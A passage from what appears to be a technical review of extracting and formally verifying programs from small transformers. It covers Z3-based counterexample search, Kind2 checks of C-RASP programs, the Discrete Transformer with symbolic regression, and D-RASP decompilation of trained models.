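Lee and colleagues used Transformer Program Verification (TPV), an existing open-source framework that uses the solver Z3 to search for an input that a given program gets wrong. Gaunt and colleagues had used solvers for a different task, finding a program that fits given examples.

TPV rebuilds the hard model from its weights and writes its operations and classifier weights as constraints. For histogram inputs of seven symbols, the result looks roughly like this:

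```
unknowns:    x1, ..., x7, each one of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5
head:        count_i    = number of positions j with x_j == x_i
classifier:  score_i(a) = weight(a) * count_i + other terms
             answer_i   = the label a with the highest score_i(a)
violation:   for some i, answer_i is not the true count of x_i
```

The last line states the opposite of what the program should do. If Z3 finds values that satisfy every line, they form an input that the encoded model gets wrong. If it proves that no such values exist ("unsat"), the encoded model is right on every input of that length, but each length needs its own query.

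A person has to define what counts as a violation for each task. For sorting, the output must contain the same numbers as the input, in ascending order. For brackets, every label must be right, and a string must stay invalid after its first error. The check for frequency ranking is incomplete. It requires that every symbol appears and that the counts never increase, but it ignores the order of tied symbols, so a program that ranks ties wrongly could still pass.

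A counterexample that Z3 finds for the formula may not hold for the program if the translation contains a mistake. Lee and colleagues therefore run the extracted Python code on each counterexample and accept it only if the code's answer is wrong. Otherwise they exclude that input and search again, up to 20 times. If they reach this limit or the solver runs out of time, the result is inconclusive.

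Running the code protects only against false alarms. If the translation hides a real error, Z3 returns "unsat" and gives no input to try. Rounding could cause this when two answers have almost equal scores, because a formula can use exact numbers while the program uses rounded ones. Somani states that the paper's proofs cover an exact version of the circuit rather than the rounded arithmetic that the software performs.

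### Seven copies of the same symbol

The histogram program that Lee and colleagues selected from their large search gave the right answer on every sampled test input. Z3 then found that it fails when the input is seven 4s. The correct output is 7 at every position, but the program returns 6.

The code counts the seven 4s correctly. However, the classifier's file has columns only for the answers 1 to 6, so the program cannot return 7. These columns come from the labels in the training data, where no example had the answer 7.

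Such examples are rare in random data. Only one in 46,656 inputs of seven symbols repeats the same symbol throughout. Even if all 20,000 examples in the standard recipe had seven symbols, the chance of including one would be about one in three. A test set drawn the same way will usually lack them too, which is how the program could get a perfect score.

Lee and colleagues ran another model of the same size, trained from a different random start, on all 335,922 inputs. It failed on 42 of them. Six were the inputs with seven identical symbols, and the other 36 were among the 216 inputs in which the most common symbol occurs exactly six times. The model could return 6, so a missing label can't explain those 36 errors. A test set of 2,000 inputs drawn uniformly at random from the whole domain would miss all 42 failures about 78 per cent of the time.

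Lee and colleagues then changed the training data so that about 45 per cent of the examples had deliberately high counts. Most of these repeated a single symbol, and in the rest one symbol filled at least half the positions. This added 7 to the classifier's possible answers and gave the model more training examples with the answer 6. They retrained the whole model from five random starts, and all five hard models answered all 335,922 inputs correctly.

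The original sorting program also scored perfectly on the sampled inputs, but it turned 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 into 1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3. Training with more repeated numbers made sorting worse overall, but all five retrained models correctly sorted every list of six identical numbers. Testing only the known failures would therefore have made the retrained models look better than the originals.

### Results for the nine tasks

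The table shows results for the programs that Lee and colleagues selected after they changed the training. Lengths exclude the start and end markers.

| Task | Error found? | Inputs covered, or an example of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Histogram | no | all 335,922 inputs of one to seven symbols |
| Double histogram | no | all 335,922 inputs of one to seven symbols |
| Sorting | no | all 19,530 lists of one to six numbers |
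| Reversal | yes | 3, 1, 3 becomes 3, 3, 3 |
| Brackets, one type | yes | at the training length of 15 brackets |
| Brackets, two types | yes | at the training length of 15 brackets |
| Frequency ranking | yes | 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4 gives 4, 1, 1 instead of 4, 3, 1 |
| Addition | yes | 19 + 22 gives 31 |
| Addition with hints | yes | 9 + 99 gives 107 |

All six programs with errors had scored below 100 per cent on sampled whole answers, so ordinary testing had already shown that they were imperfect. For these programs, counterexamples are useful mainly for showing what goes wrong. For example, one program for two types of bracket correctly labels a string as invalid when a closing bracket has the wrong type, but at the next bracket it treats the string as repairable again. The complete checks changed the verdict only on the original histogram and sorting programs, which had looked perfect.

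The shortest input that causes a frequency-ranking failure has two symbols, while the retrained program's training inputs had at least three. The program's output is wrong under the task's rules, but this failure is weak evidence of how well the program learned its training range. The seven-symbol failure in the table is within that range.

The three clean results don't all apply to the same version of the model. For histogram and sorting, Lee and colleagues ran the hard models. For double histogram, they used Z3 on inputs of up to six symbols and ran the extracted Python program on inputs of seven. Friedman and colleagues describe the Python code as functionally identical to the hard model, so a clean result for one should hold for the other unless the converter has a bug. Neither result carries over to the soft model, which can give very different answers.

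A clean result also doesn't cover inputs longer than those checked. The double histogram model was trained on inputs of up to eight symbols, but the checks stopped at seven, leaving out the 6⁸ = 1,679,616 inputs of length eight.

### The cost of using a solver

Z3 took 5,923 seconds, about 100 minutes, for double histogram inputs with six symbols, or seven tokens including the start marker. With seven symbols, it hadn't finished after eight hours. Lee and colleagues then ran the Python program on all 279,936 seven-symbol inputs and found no errors.

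The solver had no clear advantage here over running the program on every input. Only 46,656 inputs have six symbols, so Z3 averaged about 0.13 seconds per input, and a small program can run on many inputs in a single batch. Lee and colleagues caution that these times come from one program and one encoding, so they don't predict how long other checks would take.

A solver is more attractive when there are too many inputs to run. There are only 32,768 possible strings of 15 brackets with one bracket type, but 4¹⁵, or about 1.07 billion, with two. The Z3 solver found an error at that length in the best two-layer program for two types. It ran out of time on the six-layer program, but ordinary testing found errors in that program.

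Neither method is likely to work on the largest sorting task in Friedman and colleagues' experiments. If the markers take up as much space as in the smaller version, a full-length list has 14 numbers, each with 13 possible values. That gives about 4 × 10¹⁵ lists, and checking them at a million per second would take about 125 years. Text tasks also lack a complete property to check, because nobody can write down the correct label for every possible sentence.

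### Checking small changes inside a model

Logic can also cover properties that involve infinitely many cases. Somani studied how a modified model the size of the smallest GPT-2 predicts whether a closing quotation mark is single or double. The part under study has three connections, leading from the word embedding through one feed-forward layer and one attention head to the output scores. A short program determines which positions the attention head attends to.

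Running the circuit on all 1,280 prompts in the chosen domain is enough to check that it picks the right mark. Somani also wanted to know whether the choice would survive small changes to the final residual stream, where each number can move by any amount up to ε. Each score is a weighted sum of those numbers, so the worst possible change has a simple formula. If u is the weight vector for the chosen mark and v is the one for the other mark, the chosen mark's lead can shrink by at most

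ε × Σᵢ |uᵢ − vᵢ|

The choice is safe if its lead is larger than this. The smallest safe ε across the prompts was 0.01515, above the target of 0.01. Together, the checks took 67 seconds, including tests of whether each connection is necessary.

Somani had to build this circuit rather than find it in the trained model. This meant removing layer normalisation, replacing attention heads with programs and adjusting how those programs read and write information. On a similar task with brackets, a circuit in the same model made exactly the right choices only when it kept all 144 attention heads. Somani's result therefore shows that a designed part of a larger model can pass such checks, not that the original model does.

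### C-RASP programs and inputs of any length

All these checks limit the length of the input. Transformer Programs need this limit because their rules often list positions individually. A C-RASP program uses running counts instead, so the same code applies to strings of any length. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to check C-RASP programs without a length limit.

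They translate the program into Lustre, a language in which every variable gets a new value at each time step. One input symbol arrives per step, and each C-RASP count becomes a variable that adds to its previous value. In simplified notation, the earlier program for balanced brackets becomes:

```
opens  = is("(")  ->  pre(opens)  + is("(")
closes = is(")")  ->  pre(closes) + is(")")
bad    = closes > opens
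bads   = is(bad)  ->  pre(bads)   + is(bad)
accept = (opens == closes) and (bads == 0)
```

Here `is` gives 1 for true and 0 for false, and `pre` gives a variable's value at the previous step. The part before each arrow applies at the first step, and the part after it applies at all later steps.

Kind2, a model checker for Lustre, tries to prove that a property holds at every step. Jiang and colleagues use it to check whether two programs accept the same strings, or whether one accepts only strings that the other also accepts. If the property fails, Kind2 provides a string that shows the difference.

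A finite proof by induction can cover every length. Suppose another bracket program counts the good positions, meaning those that are not bad, and requires this count to equal the total number of positions. At the first step, the bad and good counts add up to one, which is also the number of positions so far. Each later step adds one to both this sum and the number of positions, so the two stay equal. "No bad positions" and "all positions good" therefore mean the same thing for strings of every length.

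### Learning C-RASP programs by local search

Jiang and colleagues also learn C-RASP programs from examples, without training a transformer. They fix the number of rules and the largest constant, then repeatedly change one rule at random. Each program gets a penalty:

E = 1,000 × wrong examples + 200 × unused rules + 100 × program size

The search always keeps a change that doesn't raise the penalty. It keeps a change that raises the penalty by Δ with probability exp(−Δ/T), where the temperature T falls during the search. This method, simulated annealing, is meant to let the search escape from poor programs. But the smallest possible increase is 100 and T starts at 1, so the probability is at most e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Unless the code rescales these values, the search almost never accepts a worse program. Every candidate is already discrete, so no accuracy can be lost later in converting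 a soft model to a discrete one.

Jiang and colleagues tested the search on 18 languages that C-RASP can express, with 1,000 examples per language and strings of up to 100 symbols. They used 80 per cent of the examples for the search and the rest for evaluation. On 13 of the languages, the search found a program that was right on every example in both sets. The search took between 1.3 and 90 seconds per language, including the languages where it didn't find such a program.

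Jiang and colleagues ran two further experiments that combined the search with Kind2. In the first, they supplied a correct program and searched for a simpler one that accepts exactly the same strings. In the second, they supplied examples and a partial specification, and required the learned program to accept only strings that the specification allows. Whenever a check failed, they added Kind2's counterexample to the data and continued the search. The table gives the total search and checking time for some of the languages. A dash means the search found no fully accurate program within its 300-second limit.

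| Language | Accuracy on evaluation examples (%) | Equivalent program (seconds) | Program within a specification (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More of one letter than another, or equal | 100 | 24.7 | 70.3 |
| a's followed by b's | 100 | 54.5 | 19.1 |
| Equal blocks of a's, b's and c's | 100 | 131.1 | – |
| Balanced brackets | 99.5 | 69.4 | – |
| Brackets nested at most 2 deep | 100 | 154.7 | 116.7 |
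| Brackets nested at most 12 deep | 98.0 | – | – |

The search for an equivalent program succeeded on 15 of the 18 languages, and the search within a specification succeeded on 11. Checking took longer than searching in 11 of the 15 successful searches for an equivalent program. On parity, which C-RASP can't express, the search reached only 82.5 per cent accuracy on the evaluation examples.

Jiang and colleagues also trained standard transformers. On strings made only of an even number of a's, the transformer scored 69.4 per cent at its training lengths and 53.2 per cent on strings of 101 to 150 symbols, while local search found a program that was right on every example. This is weak evidence that local search works better, because the transformer's low scores may reflect poor training. Huang, Yang and colleagues had trained transformers that generalised well on all 13 regular languages for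 which they found C-RASP programs.

### What each check guarantees

The two experiments with Kind2 provide different guarantees. A program that passes the equivalence check is right on every string if the supplied program is right, although an even simpler one might exist. A program that stays within a specification never accepts a forbidden string, but it may reject strings it should accept. Jiang and colleagues claim 100 per cent accuracy on all inputs in both cases, which is too strong for the specification check unless the specification and examples rule out these wrong rejections.

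The supplied program can also be wrong. Jiang and colleagues define their majority language as strings with at least as many a's as b's, but their printed program accepts strings with at least as many b's as a's. Swapping the letters doesn't make the task easier or harder. But if someone used that program as the specification for the language described in words, Kind2 would correctly confirm equivalence to the wrong program.

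*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* proves that, when inputs have no maximum length, no algorithm can always decide whether a C-RASP program accepts at least one string. The proof turns equations with whole-number unknowns into C-RASP programs. Each unknown's value is the number of times a particular letter appears in the string, and the program accepts the string only if those values solve the equations. An algorithm that could always decide whether a program accepts at least one string could therefore decide whether any given set of these equations has a solution, which mathematicians have proved impossible.

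The same limit applies to checking whether two programs are equivalent, because comparing a program with one that rejects everything would show whether it accepts any input. Kind2 can prove many cases, but it can't settle every one. If inputs have a maximum length, running every input always gives an answer eventually.

| Check | Object checked | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|
| Running every input | hard model or extracted program | all inputs up to a chosen length |
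| TPV with Z3 | logical encoding of the hard model | all inputs of one chosen length |
| Lustre with Kind2 | C-RASP program found by local search | strings of every length |

The guarantee for every input length does not apply to Transformer Programs, because Jiang and colleagues' search does not involve a trained network. They know of no way to restrict a transformer before training so that a C-RASP program can be extracted from it after training.

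## Recovering formulas from a restricted numerical transformer

A Transformer Program can store categories and whole-number counts, but not a quantity such as a height of 3.7 metres. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang and colleagues apply similar restrictions to a network that carries real numbers, which they call the Discrete Transformer. No finite table can list everything such a network does, so they estimate what each part does from samples of its inputs and outputs. The code they recover therefore approximates the network, whereas a Transformer Program converts to code exactly.

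### A stream of single numbers

The residual stream at each position is a short list of numbers. It starts with the input, and each attention head and feed-forward module appends one number. A one-layer model with two heads and two feed-forward modules has five numbers per position when it reads a single input sequence.

As in a Transformer Program, learned gates select what each part reads. Zhang and colleagues use Lai-Dang and colleagues' mixture of Gumbel-softmax and Sparsemax, with a temperature that falls geometrically from 10 to 0.1 during training. Halfway through, the temperature is 1 and Sparsemax already makes up 91 per cent of the mixture.

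An attention head copies one number from the current position or an earlier one. Its gates select one number as the query and one as the key, and the head turns each into a vector so that it can compare them flexibly. It divides the range of numbers into bins, learns a vector for each boundary and interpolates between them. With boundaries at 0 and 10, the number 3 becomes 0.7 times the vector for 0 plus 0.3 times the vector for 10. The head takes the dot product of the query and key vectors, adds a learned score for the distance between the two positions, and copies the value from the highest-scoring position unchanged.

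The feed-forward modules do the arithmetic. Each one reads two numbers, passes them through a small network with one hidden layer, and writes one number. The model's output is a weighted sum of everything in the final stream.

Zhang and colleagues also tried other numbers of inputs per module. They measured the root-mean-square error (RMSE), the typical size of an error in the units of the answer. For a running sum modulo 3, the RMSE was 0.065 with one input, 0.0003 with two and 0.003 with four. For the parity of the last three bits, two inputs gave an RMSE of 0.469, hardly better than always answering 0.5, while three inputs worked almost perfectly.

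The failure on three-bit parity looks like a training problem, because the restricted network can express a solution with its two layers. One module could have computed the parity of two bits, and a module in the next layer could have combined the result with the third bit.

### Testing the heads and fitting the modules

To describe an attention head, Zhang and colleagues run the trained model on validation data and test two hypotheses about where the head looks:

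- With a fixed offset, the head copies from a set number of positions back.
- With a windowed extremum, it copies the largest or smallest of the last few numbers.

The researchers accept a hypothesis if it fits often enough, so the extracted code can differ from the network wherever the head breaks the pattern. Some heads fit neither hypothesis, but this did no harm in the benchmark because their outputs did not affect the answer. The method can recognise only the patterns its hypotheses describe, so the researchers had to add hypotheses for two extra tasks, looking up a value by its key and averaging all the numbers so far. For averaging, they also had to keep the attention soft.

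For the feed-forward modules, they use symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of data points. Their tool is PySR, which Cranmer (2023) describes in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*. PySR stores each formula as a tree. The formula xy + 2 has five nodes: the plus sign, the multiplication sign, x, y and 2. The search begins with several populations of small random formulas. It repeatedly draws a few at random, picks one of the better ones, and changes a node or swaps a branch with another formula. It occasionally simplifies the algebra and adjusts the constants with an ordinary optimiser. The search can miss the best formula because the problem is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

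PySR keeps the most accurate formula of each size and then has to choose among them. Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, give its scoring rule:

score = −log(new error / previous error) / (new size − previous size)

Suppose the best formulas with three, five and nine nodes have errors of 0.1, 0.001 and 0.0009. The step from three nodes to five scores 2.3 and the step from five to nine scores only 0.03, so PySR chooses the five-node formula even though the nine-node one is slightly more accurate.

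The number of possible formulas grows very quickly with the number of inputs, so two-input modules help. Tan and colleagues applied symbolic regression to an ordinary language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They first had to compress the input of each feed-forward layer to 32 numbers and its output to eight. Replacing one of the 28 layers with formulas raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 0.444. Compression alone raised it nearly as much in most of their comparisons, so the main obstacle was the number of inputs rather than the accuracy of the formulas.

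Once every part of a Discrete Transformer has a description, Zhang and colleagues assemble the program backwards, starting from the weighted sum that gives the answer. They drop terms with very small weights, then repeatedly replace each remaining variable with its pointer or formula until the only variables left are the original inputs.

### Parity as a formula

One task asks whether the last two bits contain an odd number of 1s. The extracted program, with shorter names and its two identical heads merged, is:

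```
prev   = the bit one position back
m      = 3.57 * (prev - 0.41) * (x - 0.41) - 0.61
output = -0.56 * m + 0.17 * x + 0.17 * prev
```

Multiplying this out gives 0.99x + 0.99prev − 2.00(x × prev) + 0.01. Zhang and colleagues simplify the program to

y = xₜ + xₜ₋₁ − 2xₜxₜ₋₁

The formula is correct for all four possible inputs, and the printed code comes close to it:

| xₜ | xₜ₋₁ | Formula | Output of the printed code |
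|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | −0.01 |

The small differences are mostly due to rounding, since the published code gives its coefficients to two decimal places.

Other formulas fit the data without expressing the rule behind them. For the running sum modulo 3, let a be the previous answer and b the new input, each of which is 0, 1 or 2. The published program reduces to roughly

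y = 0.16a + 0.15b + 0.90 − 0.66/(a + b + 0.59) − 0.56/(a + b − 2.53)

The formula's output is within 0.03 of the right answer for every allowed pair, so rounding it gives the correct result for all of them. But nothing in the formula resembles a remainder. If a is 2 and b is 4, which is not an allowed pair, it gives about 1.56, which rounds to 2, although 6 leaves no remainder when divided by 3. A reader could easily check the formula on the nine allowed pairs but would probably not guess the task from it.

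### Results against MIPS

Zhang and colleagues compared their programs with those of MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), an earlier method for recurrent networks that Michaud, Liao and colleagues introduced in *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024). A recurrent network carries information from one symbol to the next in a vector called the hidden state. MIPS looks for the smallest network that learns a task perfectly and simplifies its weights without changing its behaviour. It then looks for whole numbers or bits in the hidden states. For example, if a one-dimensional state takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, MIPS rewrites them as 1, 2, 4 and 5, because each value equals 1.5 times the corresponding whole number plus 0.2.

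The updates then become a table of whole numbers or bits, and MIPS searches for a formula that reproduces it. For binary addition, it found the method taught in schools, with one variable for the output bit and one for the carry. Michaud and colleagues used the verification tool Dafny to prove that this program adds binary numbers of any length correctly. MIPS solved 32 of their 62 tasks. It relies on the network having a finite set of states, so it fails when the network computes with continuous quantities.

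The comparison between the two methods covers 24 tasks with whole-number answers. The figures are the accuracies of the extracted programs after rounding their outputs:

| Task | MIPS | Discrete Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tasks, including parity and sums | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Binary addition | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Balanced brackets | not solved | 0.98 |
| Binary division by 3 (`div_3`) | not solved | 0.67 |
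| Motion in a magnetic field (`magnetic`) | not solved | 0.02 |

The score of 0.67 on division is weaker than it looks. If it is the fraction of bits that are correct and the inputs are random ten-bit numbers, a program that always outputs 0 would score about 0.60.

MIPS and the Discrete Transformer failed on division and magnetic motion at different stages. Michaud and colleagues kept only tasks that their recurrent networks had learned perfectly, so MIPS started from correct networks and failed to extract correct programs. The Discrete Transformer never learned the two tasks. Its mean squared error in training on division was 0.220, which gives an RMSE of 0.469, the same as the extracted program's. The RMSEs also match on magnetic motion, at about 10.6, so the extraction seems to have reproduced networks that were already wrong.

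Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their design may need more layers for longer inputs when a task combines information from many positions. Long division is such a task, because the remainder depends on every digit processed so far.

The choice of tasks also favours high scores. Zhang and colleagues excluded tasks, such as recognising palindromes, whose rules can't be written with the operators they use for symbolic regression. Of the 24 tasks they used, 22 appear in Michaud and colleagues' list of 62, and MIPS had solved 19 of those 22. They left out the other 40 tasks on the list, including 27 that MIPS had failed to solve, such as majority votes and running sums modulo 4 to 8. The operator rule can't explain every omission, because the sum of the last three numbers is also missing. The remaining two of the 24 tasks, the larger and the smaller of the last two numbers, have MIPS scores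 of 1.00 in the comparison but don't appear in Michaud and colleagues' published results.

The Discrete Transformer can read its earlier answers, which also helps it on tasks that depend on the whole sequence. It computes a running total by adding the next input to the previous total, and the parity of a string by combining the next bit with the previous parity. Computing parity this way avoids the limit that Hahn proved for hard attention. The extracted program finds the next input nine positions back, because the ten inputs come before the answers. With 20 inputs the correct offset would be 19, so the program works only at its training length.

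The Discrete Transformer extends program extraction to real-valued tasks that MIPS can't handle. On five of these tasks, including an exponential moving average and a damped oscillator, the extracted programs had RMSEs from 0.0000004 to 0.009.

### The loss falls before the choices settle

Zhang and colleagues tracked training on five tasks, measuring the discretisation gap and the share of gates whose leading option was already their final one at each epoch. The loss of the blended network fell first. The gap closed somewhat later, as the gates settled on their final options. This delay was clearest on two simulations of physical motion.

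The networks therefore learned to produce the right outputs while still using blends, and kept producing them when the choices became discrete. By contrast, most models in Lee and colleagues' double histogram experiments lost accuracy at this stage. But the five tasks measured here are all ones the method solves, and most need only two or three numbers and a short formula. The share of settled gates also has to reach 100 per cent by the end, whether or not the gates settle on good choices, so it shows only when they settled.

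Slower annealing helped a model with far more parts than it needed. On the simulation of a spring, a network with four layers, each with four heads and four modules, had a training loss of 0.0037 when annealed over 25 epochs, 0.0000024 over 50 and 0.0000004 over 100. The longer runs also included more training, so the slower schedule may not explain all of the improvement.

Extra parts also made the programs longer, often because several heads copied the same number. Penalizing the output layer's weights shortened the four-layer program that adds the last two numbers. It went from 78 lines to 22, while its RMSE stayed at about 0.0001.

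### Different constraints, different programs

In two further experiments, Zhang and colleagues changed what the network could use and got a different correct program. One task asks for the larger of the last two numbers. With feed-forward modules available, the network computes

max(xₜ, xₜ₋₁) = xₜ₋₁ + ReLU(xₜ − xₜ₋₁)

where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves others unchanged. If the current number is 3 and the previous one is 5, the formula gives 5 + 0 = 5. If they are the other way round, it gives 3 + 2 = 5. When the researchers removed all the modules, the network could no longer compute this function. Its attention heads instead learned to point directly at the larger number and copy it.

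The other experiment used the spring simulation, where xₜ is the outside force and yₜ the position. The network normally learns

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₂ + xₜ

The researchers then hid the two most recent positions, yₜ₋₁ and yₜ₋₂, and the network learned

yₜ = −yₜ₋₃ + xₜ + xₜ₋₁

The two rules are equivalent. The usual rule for the previous step is yₜ₋₁ = yₜ₋₂ − yₜ₋₃ + xₜ₋₁, and substituting it into the rule for yₜ cancels yₜ₋₂ and leaves the new formula. For a system that starts from rest under a constant force of 1, both rules give the positions 1, 2, 2, 1, 0, 0 and so on.

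In both cases, more than one program fits the training data, and the parts and inputs available to the network help determine which one it learns. Zhang and colleagues see this as a way for scientists to steer a model towards the kind of formula they want. This dependence also makes a program extracted from a restricted model weak evidence of how a standard transformer would solve the same task, since the standard model can solve it in many more ways.

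## Extracting programs from standard transformers

Researchers could avoid the difficult training and lost accuracy of Transformer Programs if an ordinary transformer already contained a short program that they could extract after training. Earlier decompilers, such as the one by Thurnherr and Riesen, started from weights that Tracr had compiled, so they couldn't show whether ordinary transformers contain such programs. Huang and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models in the usual way, with softmax attention, a shared residual stream and unconstrained feed-forward layers. They then translated the models into a RASP dialect called D-RASP (Decompiled RASP).

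### One variable for each path

A D-RASP program starts with two variables, `token` and `pos`, which hold one-hot vectors for the symbol and the position number. In the network, an embedding matrix E maps `token` to a vector, another matrix P maps `pos` to a vector, and the residual stream holds their sum. The sum doesn't show which part came from which variable, but E and P are known, so the translation can follow each part separately through every later calculation.

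Take an attention head in the first layer that compares position i with an earlier position s. If t and p are the one-hot vectors for token and position, and Q and K are the head's query and key matrices, the score is

(E tᵢ + P pᵢ)ᵀ QᵀK (E tₛ + P pₛ)

Multiplying this out gives four terms, and each becomes a `select` operation:

| Query | Key | Table of scores |
|---|---|---|
| token | token | EᵀQᵀKE |
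| token | position | EᵀQᵀKP |
| position | token | PᵀQᵀKE |
| position | position | PᵀQᵀKP |

These tables contain real numbers instead of true and false. The token–token table has a row for each query symbol and a column for each key symbol, so a reader can look up how strongly "a" attends to "b". The program adds the four scores, applies softmax, and averages `token` and `pos` separately with the resulting weights. This gives two new variables, one for the mix of symbols the head attended to and one for the mix of positions. Multiplying the matrices together eliminates the width of the residual stream. Two models for finding the most common symbol, one 16 numbers wide and the other 256, gave essentially the same program.

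Later layers work the same way, so every variable corresponds to a path through the network, such as `token` passing through one head in layer 1 and another in layer 3. The program keeps each feed-forward layer unchanged as an element-wise function, whose output starts new paths. Finally, a `project` operation turns each variable into scores for the output symbols, and the program adds up the scores.

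Huang and colleagues prove layer by layer that the translation is exact when layer normalisation is linear. If the stream entering a layer is a sum of matrices multiplied by known variables, multiplying out gives the exact attention scores, and the stream leaving the layer has the same form.

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and rescales the result. The division prevents the multiplying-out, because it depends on all the variables at once. Huang and colleagues therefore replace it with a constant:

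(x − mean)/(standard deviation) · γ + β  →  (x − mean) · γ′ + β

The replacement works if the standard deviation hardly varies between inputs, or if its variation doesn't affect the answer. There is some evidence that larger models can do without the division. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed layer normalisation from every GPT-2 model, and the largest model's loss rose by only 0.03. But they had to fine-tune the models to do this, so a program extracted afterwards would describe the fine-tuned model.

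The exact translation is enormous. Each head makes its own version of every existing variable, and Huang and colleagues also try to split each feed-forward layer into one function per variable. With four heads, the number of variables grows tenfold per layer, from 2 to 20,000 after four layers. The `select` operations compare pairs of variables, so the number of lines grows with the square of the number of variables. A one-layer model with four heads needs 56 lines, and a four-layer one needs 16,201,616. By the same formula, the smallest GPT-2 would need about 6 × 10³² lines. A Transformer Program avoids this growth because each head reads single variables and writes only one.

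### Cutting the program down

To shorten the program, Huang and colleagues remove connections that make little difference to the output. They replace what a connection carries with a constant, which gives the receiving part no information about the input. Each connection has a trainable probability of staying, and training minimises

difference from the original model's outputs + λ × expected number of connections

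A larger λ gives a shorter but less faithful program. Huang and colleagues try many values and keep the shortest program that is faithful enough.

They avoid writing out all 16 million lines by first pruning connections between whole heads and layers, since each removal deletes every path through that connection. Then they prune the surviving paths, and finally the individual query–key pairs. They fit the constants that replace layer normalisation during the same process.

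The probabilities are continuous relaxations of discrete choices, like the gates of a Transformer Program. But this search starts from a network that already solves the task, while a Transformer Program has to learn the task and choose its connections at the same time.

The next step replaces learned tables with simple ones from a small library, such as "the key equals the query" or "the key is one position before the query". A similar library for feed-forward functions includes one that returns the input unchanged and one that sets the largest entry to 1 and the rest to 0. In the published programs, library entries replaced 34 per cent of the `select` operations, 30 per cent of the `project` operations and 19 per cent of the feed-forward functions. Huang and colleagues push the values in the remaining tables towards zero and whole numbers, and they interpret the remaining functions from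 sample inputs and outputs.

Match accuracy is the share of inputs on which the program and the original model agree at every scored position. Huang and colleagues call a program faithful if its match accuracy is at least 90 per cent, a threshold they say they chose by common sense.

### Counting brackets with averages

One of the shortest programs comes from a one-layer model for balanced brackets nested at most four deep. The model sees the beginning of a valid string and must mark every symbol that could come next. With slightly different names, the program is:

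```
shares = aggregate(all positions equally, token)
next   = element_wise_op(shares)
scores = project(next, identity)
output = sigmoid(scores)
```

The first line computes what share of the symbols so far are opening brackets, closing brackets and start markers. There is always exactly one start marker, so its share shows how much a single symbol counts for. The second line computes a score for each possible next symbol, and positive scores mean "allowed". Huang and colleagues describe its rule as follows, where the lead is the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing brackets:

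- An opening bracket is allowed if the lead is less than four times the start marker's share.
- A closing bracket is allowed if the lead is above zero.
- The string may end if the lead is zero.

| String so far | Start marker's share | Lead | Four times the start marker's share | Allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 1 | 0 | 4 | "(" or end |
| ( | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 | "(" or ")" |
| ((() | 1/5 | 2/5 | 4/5 | "(" or ")" |
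| (((( | 1/5 | 4/5 | 4/5 | ")" |
| (()) | 1/5 | 0 | 4/5 | "(" or end |

The finished program agrees with the model on 99 per cent of test inputs. But the second line still contains a neural network, and the rule is an interpretation of that line that Huang and colleagues inferred from sample inputs. Valid strings of up to 150 brackets produce fewer than 400 different combinations of shares, so it would be easy to check the rule on all of them. A Transformer Program would automatically print a table of the output for each combination.

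### The overlap with C-RASP

C-RASP also compares counts, and Huang and colleagues proved that part of D-RASP is equivalent to it. Programs in this part don't use `pos`, and they round the results of averaging and element-wise functions to a fixed precision. Every entry in their `select` and `project` tables is either minus infinity or the logarithm of a positive fraction.

The logarithms matter because softmax exponentiates its scores. An entry of log 3 gives a symbol a weight of 3, and minus infinity gives it a weight of 0. If each "a" has weight 3 and each "b" has weight 1, two a's and four b's give the a's a share of 6/10. This share is above one half exactly when three times the number of a's exceeds the number of b's, which C-RASP can check. In the other direction, a C-RASP test of whether a string has at least as many opening as closing brackets becomes an average of +1s and −1s, since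 dividing by the length doesn't change the sign of their sum.

This result doesn't cover several of the recovered programs because they use positions. The copying program, for example, has to find the previous symbol. Huang and colleagues note that many of the learned position tables resemble the local and periodic rules in the extended version of C-RASP.

### Success rates and program sizes

Huang and colleagues trained models on 11 algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages, using inputs of up to 50 symbols. They tried up to 108 combinations of settings per task and kept the model that did best on longer inputs, along with some others for comparison. A model counts as length-generalising if it gets at least 90 per cent of whole answers right on inputs of 101 to 150 symbols. The table shows the outcome for the best model on each task:

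| | Generalised | of which extracted | Did not generalise | of which extracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic failures were parity, binary addition and copying strings with repeated symbols.

The next table describes some of the successful extractions. The line counts before pruning come from Huang and colleagues' formula, and match accuracy is in per cent.

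| Task | Layers | Heads per layer | Lines before | Lines after | Match after pruning | Match of finished program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent symbol | 1 | 4 | 56 | 3 | 98 | 99 |
| Most frequent symbol | 4 | 4 | 16,201,616 | 3 | 98 | 100 |
| Sorting | 1 | 1 | 20 | 5 | 95 | 90 |
| Reversal, no repeated symbols | 4 | 1 | 18,500 | 9 | 97 | 98 |
| Counting from one number to another | 1 | 4 | 56 | 10 | 90 | 92 |
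| Counting from one number to another | 2 | 4 | 2,016 | 11 | 94 | 86 |
| Three interleaved majority votes | 4 | 1 | 18,500 | 7 | 97 | 97 |
| Three interleaved majority votes | 2 | 2 | 440 | about 20 | 92 | 80 |
| Brackets nested at most 4 deep | 1 | 2 | 32 | 4 | 100 | 99 |
| Brackets nested at most 12 deep | 4 | 2 | 389,096 | 14 | 92 | 99 |

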